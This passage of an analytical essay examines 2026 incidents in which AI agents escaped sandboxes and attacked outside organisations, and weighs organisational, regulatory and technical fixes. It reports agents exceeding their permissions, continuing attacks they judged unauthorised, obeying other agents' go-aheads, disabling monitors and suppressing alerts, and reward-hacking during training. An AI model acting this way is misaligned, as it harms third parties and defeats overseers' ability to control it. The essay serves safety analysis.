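Communication between agents makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they cannot communicate, one gets out on average. If any agent that finds a route can share it with all the others, there is a 63 per cent chance that all 1,000 get out, so on average 632 do. Keeping agents apart is a form of loose coupling, like the separate sectors in air traffic control. It would leave the chance of a first escape unchanged but greatly limit the consequences.

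However, the July incident also had a few concentrated causes that a targeted fix could have addressed. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks, about a fifth of the total, made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, or letting an agent stop and report that it had found no solution, might have prevented much of the activity. Similarly, a small share of the Shuttle's tiles carried most of the risk. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand, but it learned how much they mattered only afterwards.

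The specific pathway was much harder to foresee. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going, because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this. An analyst would have had to imagine an attack on another company to satisfy a rule that the test did not contain.

### Models change quickly, but tests are cheap

Airliner manufacturers keep the same basic design for decades, but AI developers do not. An internal research model that had begun training in May or June was behind most of the July attack, and by August OpenAI was preparing safeguards for another model, Astra. A lesson about one model's behaviour may not apply to its successor.

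Some fixes, such as a monitor, a network barrier or a rule about stopping tests, can stay in place when the model changes, as air traffic control does when aircraft are replaced. They still need testing against each new model, because a barrier that contained the last model may be too weak for the next.

AI developers have one advantage over reactor operators because they can run the same agent many times with and without a safety measure and count how often it misbehaves. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in 1 run out of 1,000, and a measure halves that rate. A company would need about 45,000 runs with the measure and 45,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. That would take a lot of computing, but the same comparison for core melts would take more than a thousand years.

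This kind of trial can test a change to an agent's training or permissions but not a change to the company, because there are too few companies and each has only one board and one safety department. A large developer could, however, introduce a new rule in some research teams a few months before others, as English hospitals did with the programme against catheter infections, and compare how quickly staff in each group deal with warnings.

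Repeated tests also have limits. Agents may behave differently when a task looks like a test, and researchers count only the behaviour they think to look for. Testing can be dangerous too, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

Records of small incidents could show how much remains unknown. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a lawsuit's claim that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If OpenAI published how many of these incidents were the only ones of their type, outsiders could make a Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next would be of a new type. The true chance would probably be higher, because each new model changes the conditions.

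### Do measures aimed at staff affect AI agents?

A slower timetable helps a tired sailor directly, but an AI agent does not get tired or earn a bonus. Organisational changes can still affect agents through staff decisions about training, testing and supervision.

Training matters most. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for results, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as looking for hidden files or probing the system's limits, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Because the training rewarded this behaviour, the model may have become more likely to use similar methods in the cybersecurity tests.

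Like the bonus scheme at Texas City, the reward therefore affects many kinds of behaviour at once. Changing it could reduce the risk from many pathways that nobody has listed. But this may not require reforming the company. A few engineers could change the reward, and the company could measure the result within weeks.

Telling an agent the rules may not be enough to make it follow them. Some agents in the July incident wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and carried on. In one case an agent paused, then resumed when another agent sent it a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. Even without knowing why the agents behaved this way, developers can test whether agents follow harmful instructions from other agents and train them not to.

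If a company monitors an agent with a copy of the same model, it also risks a common-cause failure, because both may overlook the same problem. Human inspectors share this weakness to a lesser degree, since a company that doubts one can ask another with different training. Adding more copies would help little, but a different kind of monitor, or a limit built into the hardware, would make the barriers more independent.

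### What the companies changed

OpenAI made changes of every kind after July and set them out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that statement, OpenAI now keeps the training environments for its most capable models off the live internet. It has also built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

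| Response | Type | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the route found in early July | Event-specific | No other route being open |
| Keeping frontier training off the live internet | Class-wide | Engineers finding every connection |
| Monitoring agents' actions and written reasoning | Class-wide | Agents being unable to disable or mislead the monitor |
| Stopping output within 35 seconds | Class-wide | Someone noticing a problem and giving the order |
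| Strengthening and centralising incident response | Systemic | Warnings reaching the people in charge |
| Requiring evidence of safety before training continues | Systemic | Someone being willing to refuse |
| Moving product engineers to safety work | Systemic | The change lasting |

The stopping system would not have been enough in July, because the alarm came 11 days after the agents regained internet access. Faster detection would have mattered more. In August OpenAI said it aimed to send alerts within 30 minutes of worrying activity (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*).

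Isolation failed again on 20 September. A model in training used a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The harm seems to have been much smaller than in July. Two incidents are too few to tell whether the new safeguards were the reason, but the second shows that they had not blocked every route to the internet.

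OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about sandboxes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company no longer considers isolation enough to contain highly capable models, and now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. But in October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent can turn off its monitor, the company is relying on the sandbox alone while believing it has both protections.

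Requiring evidence could be the most important organisational change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

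If a company judges its own safety case, no regulator can reject it, and writing it may become a paperwork exercise, as it did for the Nimrod. OpenAI's statement that its process slows releases is weak evidence that the documents affect decisions. A list of training runs that the company changed or cancelled because of the documents would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI also moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work for its first "safety sprint", according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported in Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of a big cultural change across the industry. The number of engineers is easier to check than the culture. But a sprint is temporary, and NASA's safety staff shrank within a decade of Challenger, so the number still doing safety work in two years will be more informative than the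 number who switched.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that models from Anthropic, a rival developer, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A pause blocks every pathway through the halted work, including unknown ones, but only until the work resumes. After that, any reduction in risk depends on what the company fixed during the pause.

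### One cause or several?

If the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had a single cause, removing it could prevent many more incidents. If each had a different cause, developers would have to address the causes separately or rely on controls that cover a whole class of incidents.

Misconfigured tests are the simplest candidate for a shared cause. If one contractor set up all of Anthropic's faulty tests and made the same mistake each time, the three breaches would amount to one repeated failure. The remedy could be a checklist for connecting tests to the internet, or a second contractor to inspect the first one's work. As with bad steel on an oil platform, a company could fix this kind of cause without changing its culture.

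That explanation fits OpenAI's July incident less well, since the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses. A more general cause could be that developers train models to keep trying and then give them very hard tasks with reduced safeguards. OpenAI moved towards this view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models attempting hard tasks with methods their developers had not intended. Treating the attack as a security problem leads to stronger sandboxes, while the later diagnosis leads to different training.

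California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed before safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

Both statements could be true. If every developer has the problem, a bad culture specific to OpenAI is unlikely to be the main cause, but competition could put similar pressure on all of them, as it did on the ferry companies. The 80 incidents were OpenAI's own reports of lost control in testing, not confirmed attacks. They do not settle the question, because there is no figure for how many tests OpenAI ran or how often rivals lost control, and a company that looks harder for such incidents will find more of them.

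The lawsuit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its business practices, which would be a systemic measure imposed from outside. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

### What companies promise

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

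| Subject | Scores of the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Risk culture | 8 scored 10% or lower; the highest was NVIDIA, at 75% |
| An executive responsible for risk | 8 scored 0%; the highest was Anthropic, at 75% |
| Internal audit | 7 scored 0%; the highest was Microsoft, at 50% |
| Measures against loss of control | 9 scored 10% or lower; the highest was OpenAI, at 30% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside assessors' findings | All 12 scored 0% |
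| A process for deciding whether to go ahead | 10 scored 50% or higher |

A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, and 75 per cent on governance alone. Since at least one company has already promised each of these practices, the others cannot easily call them impossible.

Most frameworks scored close to zero for looking for unknown risks. They focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The systemic argument predicts this weakness, although a company could correct it with more open-ended testing.

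A company's safety body may have little power. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about a model and recommends what to do. It scored only 50 per cent for having people who can challenge management, because its leaders can decide without the group. Hopkins's advice about reporting lines applies here because an adviser whom managers can bypass will find it hard to stop a profitable release.

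The scores are based on what companies have written, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. A company with careful staff and a short document would score worse than one with a long document that nobody follows. Many commitments also use vague phrases, such as "as appropriate", that let managers decide later. Some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

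Companies with high governance scores have not had fewer known incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and third for governance, yet both had agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026. This does not show that governance is useless. These two companies develop some of the most capable models, probably do more testing than other developers, and have published details of what went wrong, so they would appear less safe than a company that tested less and disclosed nothing.

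No published study seems to have measured whether a better risk culture, a larger safety team or an outside audit reduces incidents at AI companies. The available evidence consists of frameworks, which set out what companies promise, and reports of what went wrong at a few of them. Nobody has yet compared incident rates before and after an organisational change, or between companies, using the same definition of an incident and a count of the tests each company ran.

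### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with risk culture directly. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to promote a "healthy risk culture", and gives examples of what that looks like:

- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff
- staff can challenge decisions about serious risks
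- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns
- the company does not retaliate against people who report concerns to the authorities

These are more specific than an instruction to improve the culture, and a regulator could check several of them. The survey would measure something close to safety climate, but nobody knows whether that predicts escapes by AI agents, and managers could coach staff on their answers beforehand.

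California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage risks from models they use only internally. That matters because the model behind most of the July attack was internal. The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. It does not require an independent audit.

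A reporting channel could help when managers ignore or suppress a warning. It would have helped less with the warning in May, which seems to have got lost between teams. The company needed a rule about who must be told of such a warning and what they must stop.

The law also lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may encourage companies to keep their promises, but they also give companies a reason to make weaker ones, such as saying that managers "may consider" a pause, which is very hard to violate.

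### Outside assessors and competition

Barkett and colleagues want assessors who do not depend on a developer's permission or money, and who can publish what they find. Their model is the NTSB, which investigates accidents independently of both the airlines and the FAA. They also want an anonymous system for reporting incidents without punishment, like the one pilots use.

OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it gave four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models, data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. The access is part of OpenAI's commitments under a voluntary accord with the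 White House.

This is much more access than outsiders usually get, and the assessors may find failures that OpenAI's staff have missed. But the access depends on an agreement with the company they are assessing, so they are less independent than the NTSB. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Random inspections reduced injuries in California partly because employers could not choose whether the inspector came. An assessor has less power if the company can decline to invite them back.

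Competition limits what one developer can do alone. After its pause in September, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes the company's 30 November proposal for thresholds that no developer should cross without showing that its safeguards are good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. In its earlier policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asked governments to change developers' incentives.

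If rivals had to follow the same rule, a cautious developer would lose less by stopping. Townsend Thoresen could not have made this kind of change alone. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that slow its rivals when it has paused, though that does not make the argument wrong.

The rule would need a limit that outsiders can check. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. An AI developer that measures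 its own progress could move its limit almost as easily as the managers at Bhopal could raise the setting on their temperature alarm.
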